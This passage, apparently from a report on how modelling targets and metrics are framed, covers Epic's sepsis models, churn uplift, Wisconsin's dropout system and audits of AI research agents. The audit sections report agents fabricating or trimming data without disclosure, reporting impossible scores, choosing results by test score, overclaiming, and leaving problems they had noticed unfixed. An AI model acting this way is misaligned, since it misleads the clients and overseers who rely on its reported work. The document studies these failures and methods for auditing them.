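*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then measured how well the model did before clinicians acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score jumps at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:55. A test that counts every prediction before 10:55 counts the jump as a 35-minute warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the criteria.

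The researchers scored the model on 77,582 hospitalisations in three ways.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so a patient flagged before clinicians acted was about as likely to have it as any other patient.

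Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs. Unlike the "final bill sent" column in a churn dataset, the antibiotic order is available when the model runs, but an alert that relies on it comes too late to be useful. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the input data encodes clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

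### Other reasons for the low scores

The model's reliance on clinicians' decisions probably doesn't explain the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predictions made earlier in a stay also have less data to use. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowered the AUC of Epic's model by the same amount, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop and leaves 0.06 for the model's use of clinicians' decisions.

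The scoring method may also have helped push the AUC below 0.5. The researchers gave each hospitalisation the highest score it reached in the period they counted, which is sensible because one high score sets off an alert. But patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, enough time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, enough for about 258. A longer period gives more chances of a high score, so a patient without sepsis could outscore one with it just by staying longer.

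*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the model's combined AUC at 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports such variation across nine hospitals. A model built from three organisations' billing records could do badly at a fourth just because that hospital bills differently.

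Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this result could be badly biased, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases.

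An invented example shows how large that bias could be. If 10 of 50 recorded patients die, the odds of death are 10 to 40. If staff later record 30 extra mild cases, all of whom survive, the odds fall by 43%, to 10 to 70, even though the same number of patients die.

### A new sepsis target that still depends on clinicians

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Its target is now Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. It also uses a different algorithm, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The last two columns use an alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

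| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before clinicians acted | Median warning before clinicians acted | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUC barely fell when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. We can't credit the improvement to the target alone, because Epic changed the algorithm and added local training at the same time. Clinicians at these sites were also receiving the alerts, and an alert that prompts them to order a culture and antibiotics can help create the sepsis record later used to score that alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no rise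 in recorded sepsis after the switch.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.94 on a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. A hospital that asks for a model to "predict sepsis" therefore still hasn't specified which definition to use.

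The paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. But its results show one large fall, to an AUC of 0.75 under Sepsis-3, when only predictions made before the first lactate test were counted.

Sepsis-3, as both teams applied it, counts a patient only if clinicians order cultures or antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treats isn't in the target. It can also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could flag sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition and still be slower than an attentive clinician, although people reading a written case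 may be more alert to sepsis than staff on a busy ward.

Wong and colleagues also excluded from their tests patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the new model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The evidence does not yet show whether the new alerts save lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one.

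### Who will leave, and who would stay if called

A retention campaign needs to change what customers do, but companies generally choose whom to contact by predicting who will leave. The customers most likely to leave can differ from those whom contact would keep, as the telephone company's four customers showed. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used field experiments to compare campaigns aimed at each group and concluded that targeting high-risk customers might be ineffective.

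The quantity to predict is the effect of the call. With $X$ for what the company knows about a customer,

$$\text{effect}(X) = P(\text{leaves} \mid X, \text{no call}) - P(\text{leaves} \mid X, \text{call})$$

Marketers use "uplift" to mean a customer's risk without a call minus their risk with one. A risk model estimates only the first of these. With data from a randomised pilot, the company can estimate uplift by training one model on the called customers and another on the uncalled ones, then subtracting the first model's predictions from the second's.

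In this invented pilot, the company ranks 40,000 customers by predicted risk, divides them into four equal groups, and calls a random half of each.

| Predicted risk | Left without a call | Left after a call | Effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40% | 42% | −2 points |
| Second | 25% | 19% | 6 points |
| Third | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Lowest | 4% | 5% | −1 point |

The risk model is excellent at ranking customers by their risk of leaving, since departures fall steadily from the top group to the bottom. But if the company can make only 10,000 calls, calling everyone in the highest-risk group makes 200 more customers leave, while calling the second group instead saves 600.

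Sleeping dogs like Costa do seem to exist. A white paper from Stochastic Solutions, a vendor with a product to sell, claims that attempts to save customers have repeatedly driven some of them away. Independent research also suggests this. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, Raghuram Iyengar said his research with Ascarza and Martin Schleicher found that recommending new plans to customers frequently had the opposite of the intended result.

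Risk can be a good guide to whom to call. If a call prevented the same fraction of departures in every group, say one in five, the effect would be 0.2 times the risk, and ranking customers by risk or by effect would give the same order. Effects are also harder to estimate than risk. Among 1,000 customers of whom 25% leave, the standard error of the departure rate is about 1.4 percentage points. If the company calls half of them, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 2.7 points. Halving that error takes four times as many customers, so a company with a small pilot may do better with a good risk model than with a noisy estimate of the effect.

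Like the finance director in the telephone example, the marketing researcher Aurélie Lemmens would rank customers by the extra profit from contacting them. She calls this extra profit "profit lift" in an article from the Rotterdam School of Management.

A poor campaign can also fail under any target. If the discount is too small to interest anyone, calls have close to zero effect on every customer, and a better list won't help. An experiment that contacts customers at random can detect this, because it would find no group in which calls reduced departures. The American Marketing Association later announced in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* that Ascarza's article had won a prize for its long-term contribution to marketing. The prize is good evidence that the article influenced researchers, but not of how many companies have changed their call lists.

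### A dropout warning without a plan

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades six to nine to predict the pupil's chance of graduating. To make the predictions accurate, its builders had the system search many candidate models and average some of the best, according to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020).

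The department said the predictions could lead to "critical interventions that prevent students from actually dropping out". But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on a score and didn't systematically record how they responded. A teacher might learn that a pupil had a 60% chance of graduating, but not whether tutoring, a call to the parents or a different timetable would raise that chance.

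Accuracy can't show whether such a system works, and can even mislead. Suppose it correctly predicts that each of 100 pupils has a 40% chance of dropping out if the schools do nothing. If the schools do nothing, about 40 drop out, as predicted. If the schools help and halve the risk, about 20 drop out, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A department that judged the system by its accuracy would therefore rate it higher when the schools helped nobody.

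If schools give extra help to pupils above a certain risk score, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing pupils just above the cut-off with those just below it, who are otherwise nearly identical. The comparison needs many pupils, because even with 1,000 on each side and a graduation rate of about 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and a real improvement of two points could easily be mistaken for chance. Without records of what schools did, an estimated effect of zero could mean that the help didn't work or that pupils never received it.

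*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure, although neither is the same as graduating. This evidence weakens the general case against predicting risk. In Wisconsin, the lack of a plan for using the scores may have mattered more than the choice of target, because even a model that identified exactly which pupils would benefit from tutoring would not have helped them in a school without tutors.

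### How deliberate the choices were

None of the four cases is a clear example of silent misframing, because no modeller appears to have guessed the target without saying so.

Predicting cost was standard practice in care management, an example of what Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking. It may also have suited some clients, such as insurers that wanted to control spending. A health system that wants to help its sickest patients needs a different target, but the phrase "high-risk patients" covers both goals. The developers probably chose cost deliberately and probably did not examine its effect on Black patients.

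Epic explained its first sepsis target by saying that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Singh, a critic of the model, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. But Sepsis-3 was published in 2016, two years before the model's release, and Epic could have left antibiotics out of the inputs even without a better definition. This case comes closest to a silent misframing, since a hospital that acquires a "sepsis model" could easily assume that it predicts the start of the illness rather than the clinician's first order.

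A company that has always called its riskiest customers may have no choice but to predict risk. Its mistake, if any, is failing to run a pilot. In Wisconsin, the explicit goal was to help pupils graduate. The department seems to have thought schools should decide what to do about a score, which is defensible for a state agency but left no one responsible for that part of the work.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

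Researchers don't choose models to investigate at random. Kamran and colleagues chose Epic's model because so many hospitals used it, and it is easier to publish a paper about a model that affects millions of people and turns out badly than about one that does what its buyers wanted. Suppose organisations use 1,000 models and researchers examine 20, finding the wrong target in 15. The failure rate is 75% among the examined models, but it could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5% among all 1,000.

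Epic's model for unplanned readmissions held up under outside testing. Its combined AUC was 0.70, against the 0.73 that Epic had reported, in the same meta-analysis that put the company's first sepsis model at 0.65. But the AUC shows only that the model can identify patients who are likely to return to hospital. A hospital that wants fewer readmissions still has to find out which of those patients it could keep from returning.

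## Audits of work that had passed its evaluator

Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for years before outside researchers showed how little warning it gave. Auditors try to find such faults sooner by examining finished work that already has a good score or seems complete. They have found faults in most of the AI agents' work they examined, but some were plain errors, such as leakage, rather than failures of framing.

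### Mistakes that raise the score

An October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks found at least one methodological failure in most of the solutions produced by agents, according to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026). Stronger models and more elaborate harnesses didn't prevent the failures, and solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy. SnipVote is a news digest, and its account consists of two short summaries written by language models. The summaries omit the failure rate and the auditors' method, so this is weak evidence by itself.

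Leaky models score high because the held-back customers' records also contain the leaky column, such as "final bill sent". Choosing between models by score makes the problem worse. Suppose 30% of solutions leak and the leaky ones always outscore the sound ones. A client who commissions five solutions and keeps the best-scoring one gets a sound model only if all five are sound. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the client ends up with a leaky model 83% of the time.

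*LeakBench* (2026) studied clinical prediction, using data that included intensive-care records. It found that an agent that controls both the choice of inputs and the evaluation can reintroduce well-known mistakes while improving the AUC it was told to maximise. The benchmark automatically checks five aspects of validity. In small experiments, feedback from these checks helped correct the agents' decisions.

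Leakage is usually a plain error, but it can also result from a choice nobody stated. A risk model that uses the first day's blood tests is sound if the hospital wants the score after 24 hours, but it leaks if the hospital wants the score at admission. An auditor can't tell whether the model leaks without knowing when doctors will read the score.

### Sorting framing failures from plain errors

Most audits count mistakes about the goal in the same categories as mistakes in carrying out the work. *DSAEval* (2026) put 2,931 of the weaknesses it found in data-science agents, or 35.3%, under methodological and statistical reasoning. Another category covers "training, validation, or metric protocol", so choosing the wrong metric would be counted together with splitting the data badly.

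*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs, with eight models each attempting 100 research tasks. Agents overclaimed in 78.1% of runs, drew conclusions that didn't match their methods in 77.5%, and validated their results in a circular way in 69.0%. Circular validation could be a coding mistake, or it could be the telephone company's mistake of testing a model against the same closing-date column it was trained on. The most common failure, at 82.5%, was "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which apparently means that the agent recognised a problem and didn't fix it. Gemini 3 Flash did much the same in Ambig-DS when it noted that the target was unclear but didn't tell the client.

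*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data and distinguished two kinds of failure. Some agents found the right data but processed them with an unsuitable procedure, while others misunderstood what the data meant. In a churn dataset, for example, an agent that misunderstood the data might take status code 3 to mean "closed" when it means "suspended". Its code would run without errors but predict the wrong thing. Few of the failures were simple execution errors, and many looked reasonable until someone inspected them carefully. The same agent often made different mistakes on different attempts, so one correct run is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

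### Two AI research systems and their choice of metric

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project from the first idea to the written paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. A rule might accept a string only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

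They also invented two metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to strings with more kinds of shape:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat y_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in string $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the prediction $\hat y_i$ matches the label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. A model that is right about a one-shape string and wrong about a four-shape string has a plain accuracy of 50% but a shape-weighted accuracy of 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. Colour-weighted accuracy weights each string by its number of different colours instead.

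Neither metric suits the task better, so a system has no good reason to report only one. To see whether the systems would choose the more flattering metric, the researchers corrupted some test labels so that one metric came out lower. They also varied which metric the instructions listed first. Each row of the table covers ten runs.

| System | Listed first | More flattering | Reported shape-weighted only | Reported both | Reported neither |
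|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0% | 60% | 40% |
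| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not the result was favorable. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and the table supports that finding. The only possible sign of misuse is in the fourth row, and three runs in ten could easily be chance. The order in which the instructions mentioned the metrics affected the choice, which a client who lists two metrics is unlikely to expect.

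The AI Scientist v2 ignored both metrics the client had stated in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as F1, training loss or measures of its own. This was a failure to follow instructions rather than a gap in the request.

### Changed data and selective reporting

The systems sometimes changed the data as well. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It had cut down the supplied dataset or made up a new one, rather than looking at the test labels during training, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. The researchers knew that 100% was impossible because they had added the noise themselves, but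 a client looking at ordinary data would probably be pleased with the score.

The systems also chose benchmarks oddly. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best existing score on each dataset. The share of its picks from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%.

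To study selective reporting, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Each system chose which experiment to report, ten times per project. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and had the systems choose again. A system that kept the test data for the final check, as good practice requires, would have chosen the same way both times.

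After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5% of trials, down from 82.0%. It chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, which it had never done before the reversal.

Reporting the best test score among several models inflates the result, and the inflation is larger when the test set is small. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The best of the five will score about 71.7% on average on 1,000 test cases, and about 70.5% on 10,000, the number used in this experiment. The inflation from choosing among five candidates is therefore small on a large test set, but it grows with the number of candidates, and an agent can try hundreds.

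NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* covers a talk in which Shah went further than the paper, saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper describes undisclosed synthetic data, which is serious but doesn't establish an intention to deceive. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told a reporter that the core findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already carry warnings about the need for human oversight. Both systems ran on older models, including o3-mini, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

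### What auditors could see

Clients usually receive a report and a score, not a record of everything the modeller tried. To measure how much that matters, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each of four problems in 200 projects. It read either the final paper alone or the paper with the code and logs. Half of the projects contained the problem being looked for, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

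| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. It did much better with the logs and code, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only 100 of 1,000 projects had a problem, it would flag about 78 of them along with 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have a problem.

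The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, especially leakage and metric misuse, because the systems rarely or never produced them. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor also had the advantage of a prompt that described the task and gave rules for detecting the particular problem.

Other tests suggest that language models have difficulty finding real faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites one in which the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. In another, models searched manuscripts for serious errors, and at most 6.1% of the errors any model reported were real. Repeated runs of those models rarely found the same errors.

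Researchers recently had 936 AI agents each lead a study, and some of the work went through a journal that the agents ran. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that executing the code and data at the journal caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a separate project in which researchers found defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, or 84%.

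Even a complete record of an agent's work may not show whether it chose the right target or metric. The logs might show that the agent considered two columns as the target and settled on val_2. An auditor could then tell the client about the choice, which most of the Ambig-DS agents did not do, but still couldn't tell from the logs whether val_2 was the right column.

### One dataset and four sets of instructions

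The research foundation Nesta gave agents work that its own analysts had already done, an advantage most auditors lack. In Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, agents had to combine messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset. In the harder version of the task, the definitions of the figures changed partway through the series, and the agents had to make the earlier and later figures comparable.

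| Data and instructions | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No change in definition | 100% |
| Change in definition; agent told to deal with changes "as appropriate" | 0% |
| Change in definition; agent told the year and asked to adjust | About 20% |
| Change in definition; agent told exactly what changed | 100% |

Nesta describes the output of the failed runs as "a clean, confident, wrong dataset". Suppose a council counted 1,000 households in need up to 2019 and 2,300 individuals from 2020. A table that combined the two counts would show need more than doubling in a year, and a model trained on it would learn from growth that never happened.

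The agents could make the adjustment, since every run succeeded once the instructions explained the change. But they lacked knowledge of the data, and they didn't recognise the gap or look hard enough to fill it. The failure wasn't purely one of framing, because the client had asked for a comparable series and the agents were trying to make one.

Another of Nesta's tests was closer to a case of an unstated target. Agents had to estimate the average effect of various features on survey answers. When the instructions specified the programming language R, every run reported effects for individuals. When they specified Python, the runs reported effects for the population. Nesta considers both valid and attributes the difference to which software packages are popular in each language. A client who specified Python because their office uses it would have unknowingly chosen population effects.

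Agents also reanalysed a study of a policy's effect. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated a core assumption of the method. The agents didn't reach that conclusion in any run, although they raised concerns in some. On a task with a stated metric, building a classifier to maximise F1 on a hold-out set, the agents beat the human benchmark every time. Nesta first ran the tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no change with Claude Fable 5. It doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear how many the "100%" covers.

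### Research answers judged by the people who asked

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing credits. The papers' own authors, who may be the best judges of whether an answer fits their question, graded the results as conference reviewers would.

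The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, so misreading doesn't seem to have been the cause. They then tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the negative results as real findings. The question in the final paper still looked like the authors', but the experiments were too weak to answer it. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

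Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents send their drafts for AI review. In dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, so this is not a case of an evaluator passing bad work. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. Still, the flaws were plain, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced nearly all the same failures.

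### Testing a score against business results

A company can also test whether switching to a higher-scoring model improves the business. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez described such a test at the travel site Booking.com in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019). They compared models' gains on past data with the models' effects on business results in randomised experiments, and found no clear relationship. They suggested one possible reason was that a model can become too good at increasing a proxy such as clicks, which may not lead to more bookings.

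If the client can say which business result matters, this method works for both human teams and agents, and nobody has to reconstruct what the client meant. However, it doesn't identify why a model brought no gain. Even a better model may bring none if the old one had already captured most of the available benefit.

### Evaluators that are too easy or too strict

A benchmark can pass an agent that hasn't done the task. According to *DSGym*, a substantial portion of the tasks in current data-science benchmarks can be solved without using the data, presumably because the agent can guess or remember the answer.

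An evaluator can also make the reverse mistake and reject work that follows the instructions. Suppose a programming task calls for software that refuses invalid dates, but the hidden tests also require the exact message "Invalid date", which isn't in the instructions. A program that refuses the date with the message "Please check the date" fails, though most clients would be happy with it.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) looked for such defects in a well-known benchmark of 731 software tasks. First, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. It looked for six patterns, including tests that require something the instructions omit and tests that contradict the instructions. After a human auditor reviewed the results, 161 tasks remained suspect. In a second audit, four agent set-ups using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every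 task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the fault of the agent or the task, which added 39 tasks to the suspect list.

The researchers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That figure includes tasks with defects that made them too easy, such as instructions that gave away part of the solution or changes in behaviour that no test checked, so it isn't the share of tasks that rejected good work. The two audits flagged only 200 tasks in total, so most of the 480 changes must have come from other checks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes the same problem in scientific coding, citing an expert audit of SciCode, a benchmark with tests written by scientists, that found many specifications and tests that reject correct solutions.

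Both mistakes affect how far a client can trust a pass. Let $t$ be the share of solutions that do what the client wanted, $u$ the share of those that the evaluator wrongly rejects, and $w$ the share of unsuitable solutions that it wrongly passes. Then

$$P(\text{suitable} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{t(1-u)}{t(1-u)+(1-t)w}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are suitable, and the evaluator passes 54 of them and 16 of the 40 unsuitable ones. Of the 70 that pass, 77% are suitable. An audit of only those 70 would find the 16 unsuitable solutions but miss the six suitable ones that the evaluator rejected. To find those, an audit must also examine failures, as the second SWE-Bench Pro audit did.

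### Real tasks without an agreed answer

Audits can use tasks unaltered, whereas Ambig-DS had to alter them. Nesta's spreadsheets and the two unpublished research questions came from real work, with whatever context and confusion the original analysts faced. An audit with a large random sample of such tasks could estimate how often modellers go wrong in practice, but none of these audits had one. Luo and colleagues gave up realism and used an invented task so that they would know exactly which behaviour to count.

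A drawback of auditing real tasks is that nobody may have recorded the intended framing. Two auditors of the telephone company's model could read "customers we should call" differently, and one might pass the model while the other fails it. They couldn't settle the disagreement by collecting more logs, and the manager who wrote the request may no longer remember which reading she meant.

If you ask her after the model is finished, she will have seen the call list and its score, and may decide that she wanted likely leavers all along. This was less of a risk for the researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because they had spent months on their questions before they saw the agents' answers.

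## Tests of methods for settling the target and the metric

An audit of a finished model depends on someone remembering what the request meant, so it would be better to settle the target and the metric earlier. In some methods, the client compares models, answers a questionnaire or criticises a rough prototype. In others, the modeller writes down its assumptions. These methods all seem sensible, but few of the tests check whether they lead to better choices.

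### Finding a metric by comparing models

The manager of the maintenance team with 1,000 machines may know that a missed failure is worse than a needless inspection, but not how many times worse. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method, called metric elicitation, that doesn't require her to give a number. She sees how often each of two models is right and how often it makes each type of error, then says which model she prefers. Over repeated comparisons, her answers narrow down the trade-off she has in mind.

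In the simplest case there is one unknown weight, $a$:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{true-positive rate} + (1-a) \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

Here the true-positive rate is the share of failing machines that the model flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of sound machines that it does not flag. If one model is better on the first rate and the other on the second, they score equally at some value of $a$, and the client's preference shows whether her own $a$ is above or below it. The modeller can halve the remaining range with each reliable answer by always picking a pair that scores equally at its midpoint. In these invented comparisons, each profile gives the true-positive rate and then the true-negative rate.

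| Profile A | Profile B | Equal at $a$ = | Client prefers | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | 60% / 90% | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 90% / 40% | 80% / 70% | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 86% / 60% | 80% / 70% | 0.625 | A | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Four answers leave 1/16 of the original range, and seven leave 1/128.

Rates can mislead the client, though. Only 50 of the 1,000 machines will fail, so in the last row profile A catches three more failures but requires 95 more needless inspections. The manager might well change her answer if she saw those numbers. Hiranandani and colleagues define their score on shares of all cases instead of rates, so their weight translates directly into how bad one error is relative to the other.

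Their procedure also needs four answers per halving rather than one. The client compares five evenly spaced settings across the remaining range, each with the next. A client with a stable trade-off should find that the profiles improve up to some point and then get worse, and the procedure keeps the half of the range around that point. Reaching 1/128 therefore takes 28 answers instead of seven, but the search can also help recover more complicated metrics such as F1.

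Inconsistent answers do more damage than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose the manager's true weight is 0.7, the modeller uses the one-answer version, and the manager misjudges the first pair. The range becomes 0 to 0.5, so even if she answers every later question correctly, the estimate can only approach 0.5. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 82%, but takes up to 21 comparisons.

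In the four-comparison version, the client's answers can contradict each other, for example if she says that the profiles get better, then worse, then better again. The method then follows a preset rule about which half to keep instead of asking her again. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if she makes mistakes only when two profiles are within a small margin of each other by her own standards. The part of the bound due to her mistakes grows with the square root of that margin. The proof doesn't cover a client who misreads the chart or changes her mind.

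### Ten people and a cancer test

The experiments in that paper used simulated answers. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) then tested the method on ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. In each comparison, participants looked at charts of how two cancer-diagnosis systems would classify 100 patients and chose the system they preferred. The stopping rule implies 20 comparisons per person. Each participant then judged 15 random pairs, and the metric inferred from the earlier comparisons predicted those choices 73% to 100% of the time, with an average of 91%.

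All ten participants thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but their inferred weights differed widely. For one participant, a missed cancer counted about 1.8 times as much as a false alarm, which means treating a patient as positive once the chance of cancer reaches 36%. For two others, it counted about 31 times as much, which lowers the threshold to 3%. The figure of 31 is rough because the search narrowed the ratio only to between 20 and 63. Near the end of the scale, a small change in the weight changes the ratio a lot.

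In interviews, none of the participants could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, and they agreed that comparing profiles was easier. This is probably the study's best evidence for the method. The 91% is harder to interpret because, as Ali and colleagues point out, they had no baseline. Many of the random pairs may have been easy, in which case almost any metric that heavily penalises missed cancers would predict the answers. It would help to know how well one participant's metric predicts another's choices.

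These participants were not clients who had to use the resulting model. However, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) says that this format, comparing pairs of classifiers, is already common in industry.

When a request is ambiguous, a bigger limitation is that elicitation starts after someone has chosen the target. The modeller needs a trained model to produce the profiles, and counts that model's errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are closing dates, the telephone company's manager could answer 20 questions consistently without learning that a call would do almost nothing for Adams.

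### A questionnaire for medical images

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers a decision tree for choosing metrics in biomedical image analysis. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the problem, including whether one kind of error is worse than another, how common each class is, whether the structures in the image are small, and whether their exact boundaries matter. The answers determine the path through the tree.

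The fingerprint begins with the type of problem, since a metric for the wrong type can hide serious failures. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 900 pixels and nine lesions of 10 pixels each, and a model outlines the large one perfectly but misses the others. The Dice score, which is F1 calculated on pixels, is

$$\frac{2 \times 900}{900 + 990} = 0.95$$

although the model has found only one lesion in ten. If the doctor needs to know where all the lesions are, this is a detection problem, and the tree leads to metrics that count objects.

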